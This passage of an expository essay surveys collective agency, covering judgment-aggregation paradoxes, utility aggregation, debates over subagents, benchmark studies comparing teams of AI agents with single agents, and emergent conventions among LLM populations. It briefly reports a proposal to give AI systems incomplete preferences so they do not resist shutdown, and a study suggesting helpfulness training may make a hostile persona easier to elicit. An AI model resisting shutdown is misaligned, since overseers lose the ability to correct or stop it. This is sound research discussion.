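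By contrast, a firm defending its market share may replace a supplier that fails or a manager who misses the target. Its budgets and records preserve the goal when people leave. *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering* (Casadei, 2023) similarly distinguishes groups that form through internal or external causes from groups that share a purpose.

Evans and colleagues blur the distinction between a group's capability and its goals. They describe a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, and conclude that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was", which is a claim about capability. They also make a claim about goals, writing that corporations and states act with a collective agency that no member fully controls. The scribe's work would have looked the same whether the accounts served a palace that pursued a plan or only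 helped many separate people to trade.

People deliberately made most firms and states into agents, using contracts, voting rules and offices with defined powers. With these in place, a committee can still reach inconsistent judgements even though each member is consistent.

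## Can the goals of the parts become the goals of a whole?

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found the standard example of a group contradicting itself in courts with several judges. In a contract case, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract (P) and the defendant broke it (Q). Suppose three judges vote like this:

| | P: valid contract? | Q: broken? | P and Q: liable? |
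|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the court accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q". The defendant goes free if the judges vote directly on liability, but has to pay if they vote on P and Q separately and then apply the law. The general form of this problem is called the discursive dilemma.

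List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give a more extreme case. Three workers who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that they should do so if and only if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these points, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each point, so if the chair took a vote on each point and derived the decision from the results, the group would give up the pay rise.

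Groups that decide one question at a time run into the same problem later. For example, the members of a political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. If they have also ruled out borrowing, those votes commit them to cutting other spending, even if most members oppose the cuts when they vote on them in September. A group can't pursue a lasting goal unless its earlier decisions constrain its later ones, so the dilemma matters more for collective agents than for people who vote together once.

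Majority voting on a single yes-or-no question can't produce a contradiction. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, explains that it can once the agenda contains three or more statements that can't all be true together but would be consistent if any one were dropped. In the court example, these statements are P, Q and "not liable".

### Why no similar voting rule helps

List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They consider any rule that meets three conditions:

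- It works for every combination of consistent opinions that the members might hold.
- It gives every member's opinion the same weight.
- It treats all statements alike, so that the same pattern of support always leads to the same verdict.

They also want the group to be as rational as its members. It must take a side on every statement, never accept both a statement and its opposite, and accept whatever follows from what it has already accepted. No rule can guarantee that the group will meet all of these requirements.

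The three judges show why. Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both P and Q". A rule that treats all judges alike and all statements alike must accept all three statements or reject all three. If the court accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it must accept "P and Q" because it has rejected "not both P and Q", but "P and Q" implies P, which it has also rejected. A similar argument covers every other group of two or more. Other researchers have strengthened and extended the theorem, and Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, restates what specialists regard as its "canonical" form.

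### What a consistent group gives up

A group can guarantee consistency only by dropping one of the conditions. One way is to narrow the range of opinions. If an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every statement, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it, the majority always agrees with the person in the middle. Another way is to appoint a leader whose judgements count as the group's. In both cases the group is consistent because one of its members is, and an observer could predict its judgements by studying that person.

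The group could also demand larger majorities. If it votes on *k* questions, a threshold above (*k* − 1)/*k* rules out contradictions. Fewer than 1/*k* of the members then oppose any accepted statement, so at least one member agrees with everything the group accepts. Since that member's views are consistent, the group's are too. With three questions, more than two-thirds must agree, so the three judges would have no view on the contract, the breach or the liability. List and Pettit expect that most groups with such a rule could not get anything done.

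The remaining practical option is to give some statements priority. The workers could vote only on the danger, the protection and the pay, and then act on what those votes imply, even though this would mean making a sacrifice they all oppose. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that groups which reason like this are subjects in their own right, because their views can differ so sharply from their members' views. List and Pettit conclude, more modestly, that a group can ensure that its judgements are rational only by being less responsive to its members, so it must sometimes overrule a majority of them.

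A group that can overrule its members also gives them a reason to vote dishonestly. The worker who doubts the protection knows that the sacrifice will pass if everyone votes sincerely. If she votes that the danger isn't serious, she reverses the majority on that question and defeats the sacrifice. The group's reasoning is still valid, but it now rests on a claim that two of the three workers think is false.

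### Adding up what the members want

Groups also have to combine what their members want. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that there is only one way to do this under some natural assumptions. Suppose that the members and the group all maximise expected utility, that they agree on the probabilities, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

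*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + a constant

To see why, suppose Nora and Omar run a shop together. A coin toss that gives one of them 1 unit of utility and the other nothing is worth 0.5 to each. Both are indifferent between the toss and a certain outcome that gives each of them 0.5, so Harsanyi's condition requires the partnership to be indifferent too. Its preferences can depend only on the members' expected utilities. Mixing two gambles averages expected utility in the same way for the members and for the group, so the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. A partnership that preferred the certain outcome because it is more equal would violate the condition, and people who care about equality may see this as a reason to reject the condition.

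The group's choice can depend on the weights. Suppose the shop could be near Nora's home, near Omar's home, or halfway between. A site near one person's home is worth 1 to that person and 0 to the other, and the halfway site is worth 0.6 to each. With equal weights, the halfway site wins by 1.2 to 1. If Nora's weight is twice Omar's, the site near her home wins by 2 to 1.8.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Utility has no natural unit, so doubling all of Nora's utilities would describe the same wishes but halve the weight needed to produce the same group preferences. If a group already has settled preferences, an observer who has fixed the members' scales can work out the weights from the group's choices. If it doesn't, its members need some other way to set the weights, such as bargaining or a founding agreement.

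The result also fails when members have different beliefs. Suppose Nora thinks there is an 80% chance of rain tomorrow and Omar thinks there is a 20% chance. Both would like to bet £10 on it, because each expects to gain 0.8 × £10 − 0.2 × £10 = £6. But if utility is money and the partners have equal weight, the bet is worth nothing to the partnership, because it only moves money from one partner to the other. If Nora has more weight, the partnership will approve every bet that both partners want only if it assigns at least an 80% chance to rain. To respect their shared wishes, it must therefore favour both the interests and the forecast of the same partner.

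Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, showed in 2017 that people with different beliefs can still agree on a joint plan if the weights shift towards whoever predicts better. If it rains, Nora's weight relative to Omar's would quadruple, because she thought rain four times as likely as he did. The partnership's weights would then no longer be fixed, as they are in Harsanyi's theorem.

### Theories of agents made of agents

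Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group is already an agent. Jan Kulveit wants a mathematics of "hierarchical agency" that would describe how agents form larger agents and how the levels affect each other. It should represent a company and its employees with the same kind of mathematical object while allowing them to have different beliefs, and it should let one level have goals about another, as when a company wants its staff to be more loyal. Kulveit finds active inference promising because it expresses nearly everything as beliefs at every level.

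Kulveit compares the subject to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals and gamblers had noticed similar patterns but had no common theory. He hopes the mathematics could eventually express what it means for a person to be kind to their own conflicting desires. So far, these are hopes for a theory, with no theorem that anyone could test.

One reviewer of the proposal agreed that it is worth knowing when a system of agents counts as one agent, but doubted that hierarchy is the right frame. The reviewer sketched a small model in which a choice shows intent only if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the single best choice. Suppose two players can each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both choose to toss. Each player alone might have a reason to do this, for example if they believe that an opponent would anticipate any fixed choice. But tossing both coins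 can't be the single best choice for the pair as a whole, because it gives the average value of the four possible results, which is never higher than the value of the best one. If both players choose heads, the pair can count as an agent that wants two heads.

The reviewer also pointed out that the subject might matter less for AI safety if people with conflicting parts still count as single agents, because anyone designing an AI to serve them could then ignore the parts.

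Richard Ngo prefers the term "coalitional agency" because a hierarchical theory can describe each level differently, while coalitions usually consist of smaller coalitions, as a political party consists of factions. He also objects to modelling a mind as a single utility maximiser, because that model separates beliefs from goals even though people form both from the same concepts. For example, someone who learns what an ecosystem is may form new beliefs about a marsh and also start wanting to protect it.

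Ngo instead pictures a mind as a coalition of smaller agents, which needs a way of making decisions that rewards honesty. A weighted sum of the agents' utilities doesn't reward honesty. Omar could multiply all his numbers by ten and get the shop near his home, and no one could detect the exaggeration from his choices, because utility has no natural unit.

Defenders of expected utility reply that an agent whose preferences don't fit a utility function can lose out needlessly. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea would pay a little for each swap and end up with the original drink. A coalition can also be a utility maximiser. In the pollution simulation described earlier, the voting rule that paid citizens to be honest was also the one that made each country exactly a single agent. Ngo's objection is strongest where a coalition's members and their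 influence keep changing, because no single utility function then describes the coalition accurately for long.

### Committees with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth (2019) argued that an agent can avoid pointless losses without having a utility function. His example is a two-member committee that changes its pizza order only if both members agree. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. The committee will add either topping to a plain pizza, or add the second topping to a pizza that has one, but it will never swap one topping for the other.

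These preferences are incomplete. The committee keeps whichever topping it has, even when offered a small bonus to switch. If it were indifferent between the two, the bonus would be enough to make it switch. Since its preferences never form a cycle, nobody can exploit it as they could exploit the drinker. Wentworth showed that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles, at least when the number of options is finite. He suggested that people may be better described as such committees than as single utility maximisers.

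Wentworth withdrew the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), after Nate Soares, another AI researcher, persuaded him that these committees miss opportunities. In the new example, John and David share a pizza and give the toppings these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they therefore eat mushroom on 50 evenings out of 100 and anchovy on the other 50. They could agree in advance that John will waive his veto on ten mushroom evenings, changing them to anchovy, and David will waive his on ten anchovy evenings, changing them to pepperoni. They would still have 50 evenings of anchovy, but ten evenings of mushroom would have been replaced by pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom. The two will keep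 finding such contracts until their preferences as a committee fit a single utility function.

This is a strong argument, but it relies on several assumptions. John and David must have similar beliefs about which pizzas they will be offered, or they may not find a contract that suits both. Something also has to enforce the contract, because once David has an anchovy pizza, he would do better to break it and use his veto. Economists generally hold that most real markets do not behave like a single utility maximiser. If they are right, traders are either missing many profitable contracts or finding them too hard to arrange and enforce.

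Others have replied that a single agent can have incomplete preferences without containing any members with vetoes. They argue that such an agent can avoid any course of action that is predictably worse, by its own standards, than another it could take, so it has no reason to change its preferences. The dispute matters for AI safety because the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training AI systems to have incomplete preferences so that they don't resist being shut down. If systems tend to complete their preferences, this safeguard might not last.

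### When joining benefits every member

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) ask when agents are better off as parts of a larger one. They represent each agent by the probabilities it gives to outcomes. As in active inference, these probabilities describe both what the agent expects and what it wants. The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. An agent benefits from joining if its average utility is higher under the group's probabilities than under its own.

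Suppose Eva and Finn are planning an evening out. Both lean strongly towards a concert, but they disagree about the alternatives. Linear pooling averages the probabilities they give each outcome. Logarithmic pooling with equal weights multiplies the two probabilities, takes the square root and rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

| | Concert | Cinema | Bowling | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
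| Eva alone | 80% | 19% | 1% | −0.54 for Eva |
| Finn alone | 80% | 1% | 19% | −0.54 for Finn |
| Linear pool | 80% | 10% | 10% | −0.81 for each |
| Logarithmic pool | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.51 for each |

Both members lose under linear pooling because it raises the chance of each one's least favorite outcome from 1% to 10%. Logarithmic pooling works more like a partial veto, since an outcome stays likely only if both give it some support. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never make one member better off without making another worse off. They compare linear pooling to picking a dictator at random, the same rule that failed to make countries behave like agents in the pollution simulation.

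With only two outcomes, logarithmic pooling can't benefit everyone either, because the group's probability always falls between the members' own. If they favour different outcomes, the group gives each member's favourite a lower probability than that member did. If they favour the same outcome, the group gives it a lower probability than the more confident member did. With a third outcome, both members can gain, as Eva and Finn do, by giving up options that only one of them likes.

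But "benefit" has an odd meaning in this theory. Eva's average utility would be highest, at −0.22, if the concert were certain, yet even on her own she doesn't aim for that. Part of her gain from joining is more certainty about the outcome she already favoured.

Lee and colleagues also use their theory to explain why training a language model to be helpful might make a hostile persona easier to bring out. If the helpful persona gains weight while the model's overall behaviour hardly changes, either another persona on the helpful side must lose weight or an opposing one must gain some. But they also prove that any set of probabilities can be split into any number of different agents, so being able to split a model this way doesn't show that it really contains those personas. They acknowledge that the components need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained model.

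Their other results show limits to composition. An agent that gains by joining a group may consist of smaller agents that lose, as an employee's wish for sleep might lose when the employee joins an ambitious firm. For some sets of agents, no choice of weights lets every member gain, so no amount of contact would give every member a reason to join.

To form a larger agent, connected agents with different aims therefore also need a way to settle conflicts, such as an order of priority among questions, agreed weights or an enforceable contract. The claim that parts combine "easily" is most plausible when their goals already agree, as with the closely related cells of an animal, though even a shared goal doesn't guarantee coordination.

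## Do teams of AI agents outperform one AI agent?

Collective capability is easier to measure in AI agents than in people, because a researcher can test the same model on the same task alone and in a team. The agents are usually language models that run in a loop with tools, memory and a task. The main difficulty is that teams do more computing. Five agents that confer for three rounds call the model 15 times, while a single agent may call it once, so the team could do better just because it did more work. Researchers measure this work in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. In a fair test, the single agent can use as many tokens as the team.

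### Four ways to organise a team

1. Independent attempts with a vote: several copies of a model answer the same question without seeing each other's work, and a simple program picks the most common answer.
2. Debate: each agent answers alone, reads the others' answers and revises its own. After a few rounds, the team votes or a judge picks an answer. Du and colleagues introduced this method for language models in 2023.
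3. An orchestrator with workers: one agent divides the task, gives each worker a part, checks their reports and merges them. If something is missing, it sends the work back.
4. Peers with a shared workspace: all the agents read and add to the same notes or files, and each picks up whatever seems to need doing. The comparisons below come close to this arrangement but use peers that send each other messages.

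A team's performance also depends on how it reaches decisions. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) compared votes, consensus and judges in teams of Llama 3 models. Consensus worked better for knowledge questions, while votes and judges worked better for logic problems. Teams did better when each agent first wrote its own answer, and worse when discussions ran long. Kaesberg did not give a single agent as much computing as the teams had, so these results mainly compare teams with one another.

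### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alone and in four kinds of team. The first version, from December 2025, covered 180 combinations of model, task and arrangement, and a later version covers 260. The table gives the success rate of one agent and the relative change in that rate for three of the four kinds of team.

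| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

On a sixth set of tasks, which involved typing commands to a computer, independent agents did 1.7% better than one agent, and teams with an orchestrator did 19.2% worse. Across all the tasks and arrangements, teams did 0.3% worse than one agent on average.

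The financial tasks are easy to divide because one worker can read regulatory news while another studies company filings and a third looks at operations. The Minecraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the last. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. When a team did the same task, its orchestrator assigned the recipe to one worker and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another. Only the third worker did anything necessary.

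Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is plausible, because a strong agent leaves less room for improvement while coordination takes as much effort as before. The rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software and command-line work. Kim and colleagues call it their most robust finding, but the statistical term for it lost significance once they accounted for similarities among results on the same benchmark. The term that stayed significant shows only that teams also do better on tasks that are easy for one agent. The rule also fails on the office tasks, where teams of peer agents outperformed a single agent that already succeeded 62.9% of the time.

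It is unclear whether the single agent had the same budget as the teams. Kim and colleagues say every arrangement used about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. One agent took 7.2 turns on average, and the most complex kind of team took 44.3. If the totals were equal, that team had about 108 tokens per turn and the single agent about 667, which alone could explain some of the losses. But they also describe the extra turns as 1.6 to 6.2 times the token budget, which would have given the teams an advantage.

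### How errors spread

The study measured "error amplification" at 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for peers and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator. This measure estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more wrong answers the agents gave. Independent agents failed at 63.0% of tasks and single agents at 53.4%, a ratio of only 1.18. A program joined the independent agents' outputs together without a vote, so correct answers could not outvote a mistake.

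Orchestrators caught some errors. In 16–25% of cases, single agents overlooked something they had already established, compared with 8.3% for teams with an orchestrator. But teams also make mistakes that a single agent can't, such as misreading another agent's message. These coordination errors reached 12.4% in teams that combined an orchestrator with messages between workers.

Cemri and colleagues (2025) identified 14 ways in which teams fail, which Kim and colleagues summarise as poor task specification, misalignment between agents, and faulty verification. For example, an orchestrator might forget to tell a worker which file to change, two workers might overwrite each other's edits, or a checker might approve code without running it. The catalogue helps engineers find faults, but it doesn't compare the teams with a single agent on an equal budget, so it can't show how often one agent would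 have done better.

### Giving one agent the same budget

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies of AI teams. Teams beat a single attempt by one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the lead disappeared when the model could make several independent attempts and combine them, usually by a vote. On average, teams scored 5.1 percentage points below a model given several attempts, and 1.2 points below a single agent given the same amount of one resource, such as thinking tokens or steps. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these averages describe the chosen studies and not AI teams in general.

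In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that required several linked facts. Each system had the same number of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. At every budget above the smallest, the single agent was either the best system or statistically tied with the best. In the team most like a single agent, a planner split the question into steps, workers solved them in order and passed on their results, and a final agent wrote the answer. With 100 thinking tokens, too few for useful reasoning, this team averaged 36.4% and the single agent 29.0%. With 500, the team averaged 37.6% and the single agent 39.0%. The token limits were imprecise for Google's Gemini models, and the budget did not count the tokens in the agents' instructions.

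Tran and Kiela also explain why one agent should do at least as well in principle. A message contains only information that its sender had, so it can't reveal more about the answer than the sender's full context does:

information about the answer in the context ≥ information about the answer in the messages

A single agent that has the whole context and uses it perfectly can match a team, because it could write itself the messages the team would exchange and then answer from them. Real models do not use their context perfectly.

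*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model on household tasks in a text-based game, both alone and in a team with a planner and a critic. An automated search improved the instructions for each version, using the same number of calls to the model. The team then succeeded at 76.9% of tasks and the single agent at 75.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain, but the team used 1.8 times as many calls per task. The critic never changed what the acting agent did.

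Teams can also use fewer tokens. In *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics*, a 2026 study, a single agent used about four times as many tokens as a team because it had to read the instructions for every role each time, while each team member read only its own. With a reasoning model, though, the single agent scored slightly higher than the team, at 93.2% to 90.4%.

It is still unclear whether stronger models have narrowed the gap, because the equal-budget experiments of 2026 mostly use small or older models, far weaker than the leading systems late that year. A stronger model may need less help from other agents, but it may also be better at coordinating them.

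### Does debate beat a simple vote?

A debate starts with the same independent answers that a vote would count, so it is worth holding only if the discussion improves them. Choi and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed their results. A single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average. A debate among five copies of the agent was right 71.5% of the time, but a vote on their answers before the debate was right 74.7% of the time.

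Debate is also expensive because agents read one another's replies. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, and the reply makes up a share *r* of the tokens in one attempt, the debate costs as much as

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

independent attempts. For five agents, three rounds and a reply that makes up a fifth of the tokens, this is 15 + 40 × 0.2 = 23 attempts.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested such a debate with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on exam questions. The debate scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote among 16 independent attempts scored 58.1% and used 13,982 tokens. The difference in scores is too small to show that voting is better, but debate is unlikely to be much better. All five debaters agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, while five independent attempts did so for 2.4%.

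A simple model shows how discussion can make an accurate team less accurate. Suppose that in each round of discussion, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability *a*, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability *b*. Accuracy then moves towards *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is 75% if *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1. A team that starts at 60% rises to 66% after one round, while a team that starts at 90% falls to 84%. In practice, these probabilities probably depend on how many peers disagree. A reliable outside check, such as running a program, lowers *b* because agents have less reason to abandon a correct answer.

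Discussion should help most when each agent knows something the others don't. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a puzzle like the ones Stasser and Titus gave to human groups. All five agents saw four facts that favoured a wrong option, and each also saw two of the six facts that favoured the right one. The agents chose the right option 18.2% of the time when they debated, and 1.0% of the time when they voted using nearly the same number of tokens. Both results were worse than guessing among the four options, which would be right 25% of the time. One agent with all the facts was right 92.5% of the time and used a thirtieth of the tokens.

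The debate's lead over the vote doesn't show that the agents shared what they knew, either. When messages from unrelated puzzles replaced the real ones, the score rose to 24.8%. All five agents disclosed all their private facts in only 6% of puzzles. This resembles how people on a panel discuss what everyone already knows. Larger models might share information better, however.

### Mixing different models

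Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much voting among them can improve accuracy. Errors from different models should be more independent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that combining Llama with a model from another developer made errors less alike but raised the accuracy of voting by only 0.3 points.

Mixing models in a team can also bring in weaker ones, which can outvote the strongest. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web searches. Those with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower than teams made up only of the strong model. Mixed teams of peers scored 2.0 points higher, which the researchers attribute largely to the strongest member. The study didn't compare mixed teams with repeated attempts by the best model alone, so it doesn't show whether diversity helps more than extra attempts.

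Specialists might have a larger advantage. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue mathematically that a single model must compromise between tasks that conflict during training, while specialists can each learn one task from fewer examples. Their derivation assumes the system almost always sends a task to the right specialist. That assignment can go wrong, as it did when the orchestrator divided up a three-step Minecraft task.

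### Long tasks and fresh starts

Models make more mistakes as their context fills up, so a long task may be easier for several agents that each do a part. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, compare this benefit with the cost of passing work on, since a summary can leave out something important. They use the example of an agent checking a ledger one transaction at a time. With their illustrative numbers, the chance of an error is about 1% at the first transaction, 5% at the 22nd and 19% at the 100th. Each handoff to a fresh agent has about a 2% chance of ruining the result. The chances of finishing without an error are then:

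| Transactions | One agent throughout | A fresh agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% |

In an experiment with one model, Anchan and Sen measured the two disadvantages and predicted that dividing the ledger would start to help at ten transactions. The divided system did better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, but they did not test shorter ledgers, so they have not confirmed that threshold. Their account explains how Tran and Kiela can be right about short questions while teams do better on long tasks.

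Anchan and Sen also cite a system by Meyerson and colleagues that solved a million-step puzzle without an error. It gave every step to fresh agents, which voted on the next move. They also cite a result in which a division of labour designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score on a long-context task from 57.0 to 96.5. Six systems that organised their teams automatically failed at the same task.

However, a single agent could also get a fresh start by writing itself a summary, clearing its context and continuing. Some developers already build agents that do something similar. Much of a team's advantage on long tasks may therefore come from good memory management rather than from using several agents.

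Larger teams also communicate more. From their results, Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows roughly with the 1.7th power of team size, which would mean about 157 turns for ten agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, another 2026 study, reports that in software development, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, but the team's total rose with every added agent.

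### What developers report

In June 2025, Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent sends out other agents to search in parallel. Anthropic estimated that such a system uses about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, a figure Kim and colleagues cite. A chat is a much smaller job than a research project, so this figure doesn't measure how many more tokens a team uses than one agent doing the same research. Tran and Kiela report that Anthropic attributes much of the advantage of teams to the extra computing.

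In *Holos*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) present a more ambitious platform, designed for millions of agents, with an orchestrator that assigns work through a kind of market. They say their experiments demonstrate collective intelligence on a very large scale. Most of the agents are stored descriptions of a role and its tasks, which the platform combines with a language model only when it needs them. Many agents can therefore share one underlying model and its mistakes, so the number of agents is a poor measure of how many independent opinions the system can draw on.

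### More agents or more computing?

Voting among copies of one model can succeed where a single attempt fails. This shows that repeated attempts help, but the copies don't communicate, and one copy could make all the attempts in turn. Team results support the view that intelligence is built from networks of smaller agents only if agents that communicate outperform independent attempts that use the same amount of compute.

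Many reported gains don't meet this standard. In *ST-Bench* (2026), a set of scientific research tasks, the best team scored 21.1 points above the baseline but took about 4.5 times as long to run. Another team scored 18.4 points above the baseline in 1.85 times the baseline's time. A user who cares most about the answer may gladly accept a longer run time for such large gains, but a single agent might also have improved with that much extra time.

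The financial tasks are the best case for coordination, but even there, agents that never exchanged a message improved on a single agent by 57%, about 70% of the gain that teams with an orchestrator achieved. The rest of the gain may come from coordination or from the extra turns. Researchers also decided in advance which agents could talk to each other and which would merge the results. The teams' success therefore shows that engineers can make agents work together on suitable tasks, but it is little evidence that agents easily form capable groups once they are in contact.

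## Do populations of AI agents develop aims and organisation of their own?

Unlike the teams that researchers set up for tests, larger populations of AI agents often have no designer, so any order in them has to come from the agents. Under the behavioural test for groups, a population has an aim of its own only if an observer can predict its behaviour better by treating it as a single agent than by predicting each member separately. Order alone isn't enough. When rain starts over a crowd, hundreds of umbrellas open within a minute, but an observer can predict this by considering each person separately.

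### Agreeing on a name

Conventions, such as greeting people with a handshake, can arise without anyone planning them. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) uses the naming game to test whether language models form them. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from the same list of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent can see the results of its last five games. The researchers asked each agent to maximise its own points and did not mention that it belonged to a population.

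Populations of 24 agents agreed on a single letter with all four AI models in the study, and three of the models got there within about 15 rounds. Populations of 200 also reached agreement. A simple mathematical model, in which agents use past games to guess what the next partner will say, produces the same pattern. Agreement therefore doesn't require any agent, or the population as a whole, to aim for it.

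Ashery and colleagues also conclude that a collective bias can emerge among agents that show none individually. When the only choices were Q and M, agents with no memory picked each about equally often, but populations settled on one letter more often than the other.

Their own data show that this bias comes from the members. In one case, an agent running Llama 3.1 has failed to match twice, first choosing Q while its partner chose M, then choosing M while its partner chose Q. It next picks M 55% of the time. If the letters in this history are swapped, an unbiased agent should pick Q 55% of the time, but the agent picks it only 15% of the time. By the third game, agents pick M 56% of the time overall. They then meet M more often in successful games, which reinforces it until the whole population uses it. The members' bias appears only once they have a history, so a tester could find it by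 giving a single agent various invented histories. The tester could then predict the population's favourite by simulating the members' choices.

Ashery and colleagues also added committed agents that used the other letter in every game, and measured how many it took to convert the rest. The share needed was 10–40% of the population in earlier theoretical models and about 25% in experiments with people. For language models, it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was already in use. The 2% was one agent in a population of 48, though the agents in that population remembered only three games, which may have made them easier to convert. Llama 3.1 populations that started with their less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

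The letter such a population favours, M, is an attractor, like a stored pattern in a Hopfield network. The members' responses to their own histories are enough to explain it, and assuming that the population itself wants M would not improve the prediction.

### Adding up to a target

The naming game rewards agents for doing the same thing, but *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a task in which they have to do different things. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the sum must match a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know how many of them there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 304 and ten agents all reason alike and name the same number, their total is always a multiple of ten, so they can never reach it. They would succeed if six said 30 and four said 31.

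Groups of ten copies of GPT-4.1 played a game under three sets of instructions, with 200 groups for each set. Some groups received only the rules. In others, each agent also received a persona with a name, an occupation and a personality. The remaining groups received personas and an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several parts provide together but not alone. A corridor light with a switch at each end is a simple case. The position of one switch says nothing about whether the light is on, but the positions of both settle it. One of Riedl's tests compares how well the group's current error predicts its next error with how well the individual guesses do:

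*S* = *I*(group's error now; its next error) − sum over agents of *I*(agent's guess now; group's next error)

Here *I* is mutual information. If *S* is positive, the group's error contains more information about the future than the sum of what each member's guess contains alone. That sum counts information more than once when several agents share it, so *S* can be negative even when there is synergy.

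This is close to, but not quite the same as, asking whether the group predicts better than its members. Anyone who knows all ten guesses and the target can calculate the group's error, so the error can't contain any information that the full set of guesses lacks. Synergy shows that one has to look at the members together, but it doesn't show that the group has a goal.

| | Rules only | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
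|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy above chance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lasting differences between agents | In some groups | In more groups | In more groups still |
| Guesses of three agents together predict the group's next error | No | No | Yes |

The success rate did not differ significantly between the three conditions. The evidence for synergy also depends on combining the groups. The combined result of the test above was highly significant, but only about 3.5% of groups passed the usual 5% threshold individually, which is no more than chance would produce. In one version of the test, the statistical evidence for synergy was strongest in the groups that had only the rules and weakest in those whose members thought about others. A group can therefore show synergy while hardly coordinating at all.

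The instruction to think about others had a clearer effect on how the agents worked together. They took on more distinct roles, and their guesses began to help predict where the group was heading. But the guesses of three agents predicted this hardly better than those of the best pair among them. Riedl explains that the agents could see only the feedback to the whole group, so each adjusted to that instead of forming ties with particular others.

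Groups with more of both synergy and redundancy (information that agents share) did better, but neither predicted success on its own. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) interprets this as a balance between pursuing the same goal and playing different roles. Riedl is cautious about the link because synergy and redundancy develop alongside performance, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

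The groups had a goal, but Riedl had given it to every member. They would still count as simple collective agents if, whenever a few members got stuck on a wrong number, the others made up the difference. Riedl varied the instructions but not the members' guesses, so the experiment doesn't test this.

### Side by side on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, gives its members no common task. Agents post, comment and vote, while people may only watch. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes participation as optional, since the agents have other jobs as personal assistants or coding tools. In its early weeks, Moltbook claimed on its homepage to have over 2.8 million agents.

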